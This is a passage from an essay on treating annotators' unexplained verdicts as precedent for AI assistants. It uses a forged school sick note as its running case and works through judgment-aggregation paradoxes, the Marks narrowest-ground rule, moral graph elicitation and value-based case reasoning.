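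None of these methods can recover exactly what the 82 were thinking, because they voted without writing anything down. Asking them now will produce explanations after the fact. Showing them the case again and asking for their reasons before they vote will produce reasons for a new verdict, and some of them may vote differently this time.

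## What is the reason when people agree on the verdict but not on why?

A project might persuade all 82 annotators who refused the boy's sick note to name their reasons, and find that the reasons differ. Suppose 30 refused because the note would mislead the school (D), 28 because the boy is a minor (M) and 24 because the note carried his parent's name (I). Each thinks her own reason outweighs his illness and the low stakes, but that the other two would not, even together. The remaining 18 annotators would help in any case.

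The project team now knows every annotator's reason but still cannot say what the panel's reason was. The panel voted 82 to 18 to refuse. D has the most supporters, but 52 of the 82 who voted to refuse think it insufficient. If the whole panel voted on each reason separately, it would reject all three grounds for refusing: D by 70 to 30, M by 72 to 28, and I by 76 to 24.

The same numbers show how the panel would vote if the project removed factors from the request but kept the illness and the low stakes.

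| Factors for declining | Votes to decline | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| D, M, I | 82 | decline |
| D, M | 58 | decline |
| D, I | 54 | decline |
| M, I | 52 | decline |
| D | 30 | help |
| M | 28 | help |
| I | 24 | help |

The panel declines whenever at least two of the three factors are present. A researcher who saw only these verdicts would think the original refusal was overdetermined, with any two factors enough to produce it. But no annotator had more than one reason, and none of the 100 believes that a refusal takes two factors. Testing altered cases would recover a rule that comes only from adding up the votes.

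Courts can end up in the same position. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, imagine three judges who disagree about free speech. Judge A gives advertising no protection and allows only content-neutral regulation of other speech. Judge B protects all speech absolutely. Judge C protects individuals' non-commercial speech absolutely, permits reasonable regulation of advertising and gives companies no protection. A different pair forms the majority in each of three cases. A and C uphold a ban on misleading advertisements, B and C strike down a ban on leaflets in public places, and A and B strike down a ban on companies campaigning in referendums.

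The court would decide any of these laws the same way if it came up again, so Kornhauser and Sager conclude that the court is consistent. They write out the rule it follows, although no judge accepts that rule. Coherence is a stricter standard, which also requires the decisions to follow from a few general premises that make up a recognisable policy, and a court can fail to meet it even when each judge's own decisions do.

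The sick-note panel's two-factor rule is consistent in this sense, but only while the same people vote. If 52% of all annotators would decline the note that the boy's mother dictated ({M, I, T, L}), about three in ten new panels of 100 would have a majority for helping.

### When every premise has a majority

The sick-note panel accepted the verdict while rejecting every reason for it, but a panel can also reject a conclusion after accepting every premise. Suppose the project tells annotators to decline if and only if the note would mislead the school about something important and the boy is too young to take responsibility for it. Three annotators answer as follows.

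| Annotator | Misleads about something important? | Too young? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | decline |
| Ben | yes | no | help |
| Chloe | no | yes | help |
| Majority | yes | yes | help |

All three have applied the instruction correctly. Ben rejects one premise because he thinks a 15-year-old can answer for his own absences. Chloe rejects the other because she thinks a true report of an illness misleads nobody about anything important. Each premise is therefore accepted by two of the three, but only Ana accepts both.

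Legal scholars call it a doctrinal paradox when majority votes on each issue lead to a different verdict than a majority vote on the outcome. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives the example of a defendant who owes damages only if he had a valid contract and broke it. One judge finds both, another finds a breach but no contract, and the third finds a contract but no breach. The defendant is liable if the court counts votes on each issue, but not if it counts votes on liability.

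The 1986 article also has an example like the sick note, with two grounds instead of three. A convicted man appeals, claiming that the police coerced his confession and that the court selected the jury improperly. Judge A accepts only the first ground, Judge B only the second and Judge C neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, but two of the three judges would overturn the conviction. Kornhauser and Sager find it unfair to keep him in prison merely because A and B cannot agree on what was wrong with his trial. They also see a case for counting votes issue by issue, which keeps both the law on confessions and the law on juries coherent.

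### An impossibility theorem

The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that majority voting is not the only method with this problem. They consider a group that must answer connected yes-or-no questions, including two independent ones, P and Q, and whether P and Q are both true. They assume that every member answers all the questions (completeness), never accepts both a claim and its negation (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from her other answers (deductive closure). They then look for a method that turns the members' answers into group answers with the same three properties and that also meets three conditions:

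- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of answers that such members could give.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who gave which answers, so nobody counts for more than anyone else.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.

No method meets all three conditions. The proof for three people uses the votes of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Two of them accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with equally many supporters must get the same treatment, so the group must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that P and Q are both true, and deductive closure then requires it to accept P, which contradicts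 its not having accepted P.

For larger odd-numbered groups, List and Pettit add members in pairs. One member of each pair accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both, so the three totals stay equal. In even-numbered groups, as many members can accept a claim as accept its negation, so the group must accept both or neither.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements, for example by restricting the answers that members may give. Suppose the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes all stand to one side of those who say no. An odd-numbered group can then decide everything by majority without contradiction, because the majority always agrees with the person in the middle. The sick-note annotators can't be lined up this way, because the supporters of D, M and I would each have to stand at an end, and a line has only two.

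A group could instead give up anonymity and let one person, such as a member of the project's staff, settle any contradiction. Or it could give up completeness and take a position only when a large enough majority agrees. List and Pettit cite a proof that contradictions cannot arise if the majority must exceed (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *k* is the number of questions. The sick note has four questions (whether D, M and I are each enough, and whether to decline), so the threshold is 75%. The panel would decline, with 82 votes, and would hold that I, the borrowed name, is not enough, with 76. Only 70 voted that D is not enough and 72 that M is not, so the panel would take no position on either.

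### Counting premises or counting conclusions

Giving up systematicity is the option closest to what courts do. The group votes on the premises and lets the conclusion follow, so every verdict has a reason with majority support. But this can commit the group to a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so each votes against the sacrifice. Yet each premise has a majority of two to one, so voting on the premises commits them to making it.

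Under the same procedure, the assistant would help the boy with the sick note even though 82 annotators objected, because none of the three grounds has a majority.

The members also have to agree on which claims are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another person's conclusion. An annotator may be more certain that the assistant should refuse this boy than of any general claim about deception. She would then adjust the general claim to fit the case. A project that treated her view of deception as a premise would get the order of her reasoning wrong.

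If the group counts conclusions instead, the verdict has majority support but may have no reason that a majority shares. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) advise judges to hold a separate "metavote" whenever counting conclusions and counting votes on each issue give different results. The judges would choose a method by considering, among other things, whether the outcome or the rationale matters more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. An annotation project could apply the same test to each type of question. When annotators are asked which of two poems they like better, the conclusion is what matters. When they are asked whether an answer about drug doses is safe, there is more reason to count votes on the separate medical facts.

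Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, argue that courts do not have to choose between votes on the outcome and votes on the issues, because judges publish their reasons as well as their votes. The majority on the outcome decides what happens to the parties. A majority on a particular issue can govern later cases, even if its answer supports the opposite outcome, and in Canada it can include judges who dissented on the result. Rich and Knowlton concede that, on one view, a court is still irrational when its answers on the issues do not support its verdict. They think this matters less for a court than for a city council, because in a court each set of votes has its own effect.

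A project that recorded annotators' answers on each ground could report that the panel declined by 82 to 18, and that at least 70 annotators thought each factor insufficient on its own. A later user would then know not to apply the verdict as a rule against deception. Users can't learn this from the usual record, which gives only the 82 to 18 vote.

### The narrowest ground

American courts have a rule for finding the holding when a majority of the Supreme Court agrees on a result but not on a reason. The rule comes from *Marks v. United States* (1977), an obscenity case in which Justice Powell had to decide what the Court had held eleven years earlier in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts*. Three justices in *Memoirs* had said the state could suppress sexual material only if, among other things, it was "utterly without redeeming social value". Justices Black and Douglas thought the First Amendment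 forbade all suppression of obscenity. Justice Stewart would have allowed the state to suppress only hard-core pornography.

In 1973 a majority adopted a new test that made convictions easier. The defendants in *Marks* had acted before then and wanted to be judged under the *Memoirs* test. The appeals court thought that test had never been law, since no more than three justices had ever supported it at one time. Powell disagreed. He wrote that when "no single rationale explaining the result enjoys the assent of five Justices", the holding is the position of those who concurred in the judgment "on the narrowest grounds", which in *Memoirs* was the position of the three justices.

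The rule works here because the reasons are nested. Black and Douglas would protect anything the three justices would protect, so a book with some redeeming social value was sure of five votes. Annotators' reasons can be nested in the same way. Suppose 40 of the 82 object to forged notes to schools, and the other 42 object to forged letters of any kind. All 82 would refuse the next forged school note, so a later user can safely treat the narrower reason as the basis for the verdict. The verdict doesn't settle whether the group would refuse a forged letter to a landlord, because only 42 have given a reason that covers it.

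D, M and I are not nested, so none of them is the narrowest reason. Some requests mislead without involving a minor, some involve a minor without misleading, and some borrow a name without doing either. A user could choose the reason with the fewest supporters, but then 24 annotators would set the rule for all 82. The user could instead require all three factors together, which is the cautious reading of the result model. All 82 annotators would refuse a request that had the same three factors and no more in its favour, but none of them thinks all three are needed.

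The Supreme Court has called the *Marks* rule "more easily stated than applied", as the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can’t Agree?* notes, and lower courts often disagree about how to use it. Some apply it only when the reasoning of one opinion fits entirely inside that of another. By that standard, the sick-note verdict has no controlling reason. Others ask which result a majority of the justices would reach in the new case, given what each wrote. That method produces the two-factor rule, so the mother's dictated note would be refused with 52 votes, on a principle that all 100 annotators reject.

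The leading example of reasons that do not nest is *Freeman v. United States* (2011), which concerned whether prisoners whose plea agreements had fixed their sentences could seek a reduction after the sentencing guidelines became more lenient. Four justices would have allowed it where the judge had relied on the guidelines in accepting the agreement. Four would have refused. Justice Sotomayor, writing alone, would have allowed it only if the agreement itself expressly used the guidelines. She might allow a reduction that the plurality would not if an agreement named a guideline range but the judge ignored it, even though her test sounds narrower. SCOTUSblog reported that lower courts had disagreed ever since about whether her opinion controlled.

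In *Hughes v. United States*, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a concurring opinion can be the holding when it shares no common rationale with the plurality's. Richard Re, a law professor, filed a brief (2018) on whether the Court should abandon the *Marks* rule. The Court resolved neither issue, because a majority now agreed on the sentencing question and Justice Kennedy found it ["unnecessary to consider"] how to read *Freeman*, as SCOTUSblog reported. The ruling settled the question for prisoners but left lower courts without a method for cases in which no opinion's reasoning is contained in another's. Two years later, in *Ramos v. Louisiana*, the justices disagreed about whether one justice's opinion can bind later courts.

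### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the lack of a shared reason is often an advantage. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) he observed that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on particular outcomes. For instance, they may all support protecting an endangered species, some because they believe humans have duties to nature, others to preserve possible sources of medicine, and others on religious grounds. They might never act if they first had to settle which reason was right.

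Sunstein argued that judges should often agree on a verdict without settling the deepest questions behind it. The losing side then loses the case without an official telling it that its moral or religious convictions are mistaken. Judges are busy and have limited training in philosophy, and they are less likely to go badly wrong about one dispute than about a general theory. A narrow decision is also easier to revise when circumstances or moral views change.

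Caputo brings Sunstein's account of law into the debate about AI by comparing two legal theories to two ways of training models. Ronald Dworkin's theory, in which judges look for the principles that best justify past decisions, resembles Constitutional AI, which starts from written principles. Sunstein's theory, in which judges reason by analogy from one case to another, resembles the use of case repositories. Reasoning from cases is attractive for a divided public because the supporters of D, M and I could argue for weeks over a written principle about sick notes, but they can contribute a verdict today.

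This kind of agreement gives little guidance about the next case. The 82-vote majority shrinks to between 52 and 58 votes if the project removes any one factor, and disappears if it removes two. The annotators agreed about this boy because his request happened to offend all three groups. Asking them to write an opinion would not help, because they have three incompatible reasons.

Dworkin objects that decisions without a shared principle can treat similar people differently for no reason that anyone could give them. If the assistant refuses the boy but helps an adult with a note that misleads her employer, the boy can fairly ask why. It is true that more people objected in his case, but that does not justify the difference. Sunstein allows judges to move to a more general principle when narrower reasoning leaves them stuck. In an annotation project, this happens only if someone notices the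 problem and puts the general question to a panel.

### The same label for different reasons

Annotation researchers have mostly treated disagreement as a difference in labels. In *LiTEx*, Pingjun Hong and colleagues (2025) studied annotators who choose the same label but explain it differently. The annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. Hong and colleagues sorted the written explanations by type of reasoning and noted that people can highlight the same words for different reasons.

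A second paper from the group, *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), compared agreement on labels with agreement on explanations. Some annotators chose different labels but gave very similar explanations. Matching types of reasoning were a better sign than matching labels that two explanations meant the same thing. Neither paper deals with moral verdicts, where people may differ in other ways, but both show that counting labels can overstate or understate agreement.

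Chloe and Ana could be such a pair. Both may believe that an assistant should never help to mislead a school, and disagree only about whether a true report of an illness misleads it. Some of the 18 annotators who voted to help the boy may share that belief. If all of them did, 48 of the 100 annotators would accept deception as a sufficient reason to decline, instead of the 30 that the votes to decline suggest. The 18 would then vote to decline in the case of the pupil who was not ill, because that note was clearly false. The vote would be unanimous, but no single reason would have a majority.

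## Can a value attached to a case serve as its stated reason?

An annotator who can't say which fact decided her vote may still be able to say what she cares about, and some AI researchers think developers should collect that instead. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that models built on preferences capture "the what of a choice, not the why". A ranking of two responses cannot show, for example, that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. If a project could attach a value such as honesty to the refusal of the sick note, that value might serve in place of the opinion the 82 never wrote.

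### From an interview to a graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes moral graph elicitation, a method for collecting values. Its definition of values comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that they are criteria people use when choosing and care about as more than a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and suitable for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

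They record a value as a list of what a person pays attention to when acting on it, rather than as a single word such as "honesty", because two people who use the same word may look for different things. They give three different lists that could all be called honesty. One is about matching claims to the evidence, another about how a listener might misread one's words, and the third about whether the words feel true to oneself. None of the three is obviously the kind of honesty that a forged sick note violates.

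The method has five steps:

1. A participant picks a question that somebody might ask a chatbot and says what ChatGPT should consider when answering. A second chatbot, which runs on GPT-4, then asks what the participant paid attention to in similar choices of their own. If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects.
2. GPT-4 turns the answers into a values card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes.
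3. The software looks for an existing card with the same meaning. To count as the same, two cards must direct a person's attention to exactly the same things. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents them.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one card to another in some context, such as "when advising someone in distress". Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser.
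5. If most participants agree, the software draws an arrow, or edge, from the first card to the second and labels it with the context. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with other things that matter.

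To find the winning card for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. If some participants judge card A wiser than card B, and others judge card D wiser than card A, PageRank also counts the votes for A towards D.

### What the trial measured

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose among three questions: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose 10-year-old refuses to do homework, and one about what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The resulting graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

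Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt that the process had represented them well. Each of them also saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their card was placed fairly. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which a chain of "wiser" judgements led back to where it started, and Klingefjord and colleagues ignored its arrows. About 4% of the time they found an unresolved conflict between two values, which they left out of the graph.

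They also looked at whether the values of people with relevant experience rise to the top. In 60 conversations where someone mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As more participants voted, this card climbed to the top under PageRank, though it slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one card.

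These results show that people endorsed the cards and the graph, but not that a card explains anyone's verdict, because the participants gave no verdicts. They said what ChatGPT should consider, but nobody asked them to choose between two responses or to say whether ChatGPT should answer at all.

Klingefjord and colleagues left training to later work but outlined a procedure for it. A developer would identify the context of a conversation, look up the winning card for that context, and have annotators or a language model rate how well each response follows the card. In 2024 they reported that they were training a model on a larger graph. In December 2025 Edelman and colleagues, including all three inventors of the method, listed it among what they call thick models of value, structured representations meant to separate values from passing tastes and to support reasoning about new cases. They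 described these models as "still mostly theoretical", with "few existing implementations".

### The card as a reason

Anyone who uses one of Klingefjord and colleagues' cards in place of an opinion has to ask whether the card can do what a ratio does. The card would have to state the value that moved these annotators to this verdict, name the facts that triggered that value, show what it outweighed, and define its scope precisely enough to apply to the next case. Klingefjord and colleagues do not offer their cards as reasons for verdicts, and they do not compare them to a ratio.

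Nobody stands by a card as a court stands by its opinion, so a card has authority only if it influenced the vote. The interview provides some evidence that it did. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people find it hard to describe a path of attention they have never followed, which makes a card harder to fake than a slogan. But the interview covers other choices in a person's life. An annotator may sincerely value candour, describe three occasions on which she acted on it, and still have refused the boy because he is 15. If the interviewer asked her about the boy directly, her answer would have the usual weaknesses of self-report. The card may not even be in her words, since the software can replace her card with someone else's. When Klingefjord and colleagues checked, 95% of participants said the merged card represented them well.

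A card also leaves out the facts of the case. It lists things to look for in any situation, but doesn't record which of them the annotator found in this one. The graph does attach a context to each arrow, but a language model writes that context from the original question. For the sick note, it might write "when a minor asks for help with a document" or "when a request would mislead someone". Choosing between these phrases means choosing between M, the boy's age, and D, the misled school, and the record doesn't settle that choice.

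A card also says nothing about the losing side, so annotators who voted to help the boy could hold the same card about honesty as those who voted to decline.

In one transcript from the trial, the recorded value was broader than the one the participant accepted. She answered the question about abortion by telling the girl not to have one, because "you would be committing murder". After several questions about her own life, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users to follow their religious beliefs. She approved it on condition that the user was a Christian, and explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot replied that the card concerned only her own interactions with ChatGPT. She finally accepted it "only with fellow Christians", a limit the card does not include, and the chatbot thanked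 her for submitting her value.

The card also omits her verdict. Under it, ChatGPT should help a girl whose church permits abortion to follow her church. Klingefjord and colleagues count conversations like this as successes because they move people from slogans to values that others can share. They may be right if the aim is guidelines that a divided public can accept. But the card is a poor record of why this woman answered as she did, because it leaves out her answer and extends her reason to people she had expressly excluded.

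Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards carry over to new questions. Participants saw cards that others had written for the same question and for the other two questions, and picked those that would be wise to apply. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the rest. The software had selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own, which may have raised the second figure. Even so, the result suggests that cards apply well across questions. That is useful in a guideline, but a card that suits a question about homework as well as one about abortion gives little indication of what in either question called for it.

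### Comparing wisdom with weight

An arrow in a moral graph ("in this context, card 2 is wiser than card 1") resembles a ranking in the reason model ("in this case, D outweighs T and L"). The two differ in ways that matter for precedent, and the comparison again goes beyond what Klingefjord and colleagues claim.

The reason model ranks considerations that favour opposite outcomes, because a verdict decides between those outcomes. Two cards joined by an arrow need not favour opposite outcomes. In the trial, participants judged "Igniting Curiosity" wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" for motivating a child, because both aim at a sense of achievement and curiosity reaches it better. A parent could follow either card and give the same answer about tonight's homework.

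A factor also still counts after it loses. The boy's illness did not justify the note, but it might if combined with something else, such as a parent in hospital who can't write one. A value that loses to a wiser one, however, no longer counts in that context, because the wiser value already contains whatever was good about it.

The moral graph also has the fewest arrows where verdicts are most useful, between goods that conflict. Participants judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment to be wiser than the other. Klingefjord and colleagues would call moving from one to the other a shift in focus, a decision that some other good matters more, and their method does not record such shifts as gains in wisdom. The sick note looks like a similar conflict. Keeping faith with the school and sparing an ill boy some trouble are separate goods, and neither is a clearer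 version of the other. The 82 votes settled that conflict for one case, but a moral graph would have no arrow for it unless somebody found a card that balanced the two.

Somebody might find, for instance, a card about helping young people ask the right adult, under which the assistant would offer to draft a message to the boy's mother. That may well be better than either helping or refusing, but it would replace the panel's verdict rather than explain it.

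The evidence behind an arrow also differs from the evidence a court has when it ranks two considerations. The court has normally heard a lawyer argue for each, while participants vote after reading a story that GPT-4 wrote to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method could be affected by the model's biases and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people.

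### Honesty or care for the young

If the project skipped the interviews and gave the refusal a short label, "honesty" would fit, because the school would be misled. "Care for the young" would also fit, because the adults responsible for a 15-year-old should know when he is absent. The votes don't support one label over the other, yet the two labels lead to different answers in new cases.

| New request | Honesty | Care for the young |
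|---|---|---|
| An adult who was ill wants a letter to his employer in a colleague's name | decline | not at stake |
| The boy's mother dictates the note and he asks to have it typed up | no objection | no objection |
| A 15-year-old wants to cancel, truthfully and in his own name, the counselling his parents arranged | no objection | decline |
| A 15-year-old who stayed at home because of bullying wants a note saying he had a cold | decline | perhaps help |

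The mother's note shows what a value can add. If the credited reason is simply {M}, the assistant must refuse even with the note, because the boy is still a minor. The value, care for the young, explains why his age counted against him, and that explanation no longer applies once his mother is in charge.

The same value that explained a refusal can also be a reason to help, as the case of the bullied pupil shows. In the formal models, a factor favours one side by definition, but a value favours whichever outcome would serve it, and people can disagree about which outcome that is.

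### The fox, the ducks and the fish

Researchers in AI and law were discussing whether factors need values behind them long before chatbots were trained on annotators' votes. In 1993 Don Berman and Carole Hafner argued that programs that compare cases only by their factors leave out the purposes the law serves. They illustrated this with three old cases about people chasing wild animals, which Bench-Capon retells in *The Missing Link Revisited*.

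In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds on a beach that his complaint describes as "unpossessed and waste land". Pierson saw the chase but killed the fox and carried it off, and Post sued him. According to the majority opinion in ASU Law's *Mock Class reading Pierson v Post* (2023), both sides agreed that a fox is a wild animal and that people acquire wild animals only by "occupancy", meaning taking possession. The New York court therefore only had to decide which acts count as occupancy. It held that pursuit does not, and Post lost.

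In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, the owner of a pond made his living by luring wild ducks with decoys and selling them. His neighbour maliciously fired guns to scare the ducks away, and the pond owner won. In *Young v. Hitchens*, Young, a fisherman, was closing a net about half a mile long when his competitor Hitchens sped through the gap and caught the fish, and Young lost.

Bench-Capon and Sartor, in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (2003), describe the three cases with four factors.

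| Case | For the pursuer | Against the pursuer | Pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson* | none | animal not caught | loses |
| *Keeble* | own livelihood, own land | animal not caught | wins |
| *Young* | own livelihood | animal not caught, defendant's livelihood | loses |

If *Young* were still undecided, neither precedent would settle it under the reason model. Post, unlike Young, wasn't earning his living in *Pierson*, and in *Keeble* nobody's livelihood counted against the pond owner. A court could therefore decide for either fisherman without contradicting either precedent.

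Bench-Capon and Sartor attach a value to each factor. If the pursuer has not caught the animal, deciding against him keeps the law clear and discourages lawsuits. Deciding for someone on his own land protects the enjoyment of property. Deciding for someone who is earning a living, whichever side he is on, encourages productive work. One rule outranks another if and only if the values it promotes outrank those the other promotes, so each precedent shows a preference between values. The two fishermen can use this method to build competing theories of the same cases.

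Young would cite *Keeble*. The pond owner was earning his living, had not caught the ducks and won, so productive work must outrank fewer lawsuits:

{productive work} > {fewer lawsuits}

Young should therefore win as well. This theory ignores the pond owner's land and Hitchens's livelihood.

Hitchens could reply that the pond owner was also on his own land. *Keeble* then shows only this:

{productive work, property} > {fewer lawsuits}

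Young had no land to rely on, so the precedent no longer helps him. But Hitchens would win only if having fewer lawsuits, by itself, mattered more than productive work, and no precedent establishes that. Bench-Capon and Sartor call such a preference arbitrary.

Hitchens has a better reply, which is that he was earning his living too. He can accept Young's reading of *Keeble* and add one more preference:

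{productive work, fewer lawsuits} > {productive work}

No earlier case establishes that Hitchens's values outweigh Young's either, but this ranking is easier to accept because everything in favour of Young is also in favour of Hitchens. Bench-Capon and Sartor say that, on Berman and Hafner's analysis, the judges in *Young* seem to have reasoned this way. But Bench-Capon and Sartor decline to adopt a general rule that more values beat fewer, since two values can interfere with each other.

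Adding a value improves on using factors alone. A program that uses only factors treats Young's livelihood and Hitchens's livelihood as two unrelated facts. The value shows that they cancel out, because the same fish reach the same markets whoever catches them.

### What a purpose adds

The strongest argument for treating values as reasons is that a later user can use them to work out which differences between cases matter. Bench-Capon (2001), in *Truth and Consequence*, claims that considering social purposes gives precedents more predictive power. *The Missing Link Revisited* includes a story, said to come from Poland, about a railway station where a sign barred people with dogs from the stairway. A peasant arrived with a bear on a leash and protested that nobody could mistake it for a dog. If the sign's purpose is the passengers' peace of mind, the bear's greater size and fierceness strengthen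 the case for excluding it. Without a purpose, there is no way to judge whether those differences matter.

Purposes also help when a case contains a new fact that is on nobody's list. Bench-Capon considers the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a by-law that bans vehicles from a park. A tank that stands there as a war memorial makes no noise and endangers nobody, so banning it would serve no purpose. Whether the ban covers roller skates depends on whether the park is more for exercise or for relaxation, and the park's other rules are evidence of which. If they forbid ball games and require dogs to be on leads, a visitor can guess that roller skates are unwelcome too. An annotation project could use its other verdicts as evidence of purpose in the same way.

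Values also make it easier to handle facts that come in degrees. Bench-Capon and Sartor rank a hunter's control over an animal from no contact, through seeing, starting, wounding and mortally wounding it, to capture. The closer he is to capture, the more surely a decision for him protects property and the fewer lawsuits it would invite. In the sick-note case, care for the young would likewise explain why a younger child's request is more worrying than an older one's.

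*An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) develops the approach further, with a method for comparing conflicting precedents by the values at stake and for arguing about whether a distinction is relevant. Chorley and Bench-Capon later described the 2003 model as "entirely theoretical" and tested its assumptions in experiments on American trade-secrets cases.

### Where the ranking comes from

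These models take their values from opinions, which is a problem for verdicts that come without them. Both Young's theory and Hitchens's first reply explain *Keeble*, but they rank the values differently. In a new case with the same facts as *Keeble*, except that the plaintiff is hunting on common land, he wins if livelihood alone decided *Keeble*, but the outcome is open if livelihood and land decided it together. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest preferring the simpler theory if the land played no part in past decisions and the fuller one if it did. But finding out whether it did "requires reference back to the full text of decisions".

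Bench-Capon makes the same admission about his own ranking of values. He notes that the text of *Keeble* shows the judges wanted to encourage a trade "whereby the markets of the nation may be furnished", whereas the facts alone might wrongly suggest that owning the pond was crucial. In *Pierson* the judges mentioned "the sake of certainty, and preserving peace and order in society". He thinks that people who work from decisions without their reasons will often have no ground for preferring one precedent to another and can even be led into error. Values are very good at supplying the purposes behind a stated reason, but if *Keeble* were reduced to a bare verdict, nobody could tell which ranking of values it supports.

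Even a full opinion can mislead readers who look for values in it. In his dissent in *Pierson*, Judge Livingston praised fox hunting as a public service. Bench-Capon treats this as a serious claim about social value and suggests that his own list of factors may have needed another to reflect it. Fernandez, in *Fuzzy Rules and Clear Enough Standards*, argues that law and economics scholars have missed the dissent's tongue-in-cheek style. If she is right, the extra factor would be based on praise that was not meant seriously.

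Someone must also decide which value a factor serves, and the verdicts may not support that decision. Bench-Capon was unsure whether owning land gives a person any property in the wild animals on it, and all three cases were compatible with either answer. He imagined a pond owner suing a professional hunter who killed ducks on the owner's pond. Only a verdict in a case like that would show whether the factor "own land" serves the value of property.

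The sick note shows how much can depend on this step. The verdict has seven possible readings in terms of D, M and I. Suppose the project's staff decide that D and I both serve honesty and that M serves care for the young. The seven readings then reduce to three:

- {D}, {I} and {D, I} become honesty.
- {M} becomes care for the young.
- {D, M}, {M, I} and {D, M, I} become honesty and care together.

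Despite this apparent progress, the values give a doubtful result for the note that the boy's mother dictates, which still has M and I on one side and T and L on the other. Under Bench-Capon and Sartor's rule for ranking, I now stands for honesty and M for care, so all three readings require the assistant to refuse, whereas only three of the original seven did. The factors left this request open, but the values make refusal certain, partly in the name of honesty, although nobody would be deceived. One could reasonably object that using someone's name with their approval is not dishonest, but that is a judgement about what honesty requires, and the annotators did not record one.

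### Labels written by language models

Assigning values by hand is slow, and language models can do it for any request. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on many everyday situations. They used these lists to train a smaller model, Kaleido, which generates values, rights and duties for a new situation and predicts whether each one supports or opposes the action. For the sick note, such a model might list honesty and parental authority as opposing the request and the boy's wellbeing as supporting it.

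Because each label has a direction, it is closer to a factor than a word like "honesty" alone. But the model works from the description of the case, not the votes, so it would produce the same labels if 82 annotators had voted to help. To turn the list into a reason, somebody has to pick out the labels that agree with the verdict, and the annotators may never have considered the resulting justification. A project can check how much its labels depend on the verdict by giving a model the opposite verdict and asking it to explain that. If the model names a fitting value just as readily, its first answer was not evidence of why the panel refused.

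Researchers have also tried using profiles of values instead of labels for cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the moral judgements of people and language models. One of its prompts gives a model a profile of 60 moral values, each with an importance between 0 and 1. The model must then judge whether somebody's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable and explain why. The profile resembles the weights that policy capturing produces, but those weights belong to facts, which a case either contains or lacks. Before an importance of 0.9 for honesty can affect the verdict, the model must decide whether honesty is at stake in the boy's request and which side it supports. Two models with identical profiles could therefore give opposite verdicts while both following their profiles.

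A project could still use values cards if it changed what goes on them. A card for the sick note could begin with the principle "Schools should be able to trust that a parent wrote what a parent has signed" and list the facts of the boy's request that the principle covers. The project would add that a real illness and low stakes are not enough to override the principle, and that it does not apply when the parent has approved the text. If most of the 82 accepted the card as their reason, they would have adopted a short opinion, and its authority would come from their acceptance, not from the value in its title.

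## What do AI systems do with precedents that record only outcomes?

Some AI systems already decide new cases by finding similar past cases and reading each alongside its recorded decision. These past cases usually come without an opinion or a values card. Two experiments measured what people and language models do with such records. Several others compared models that could learn from reasons with models that had only outcomes.

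### Counting the outcomes of similar cases

Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang tested *Case Law Grounding* on people and on a language model, and published the results in 2025. Their method has three steps:

1. Retrieval: software represents each case as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. Selection: a person or a language model reads each of these cases with its decision and marks it as a precedent or as not applicable.
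3. Decision: the new case gets the most common decision among the marked precedents. If there is a tie, the closest case decides.

Lawyers have to argue for the precedents they cite. Chen and Zhang thought arguing for each choice would take too much work, so the person choosing precedents records only whether a case is a good one, not why.

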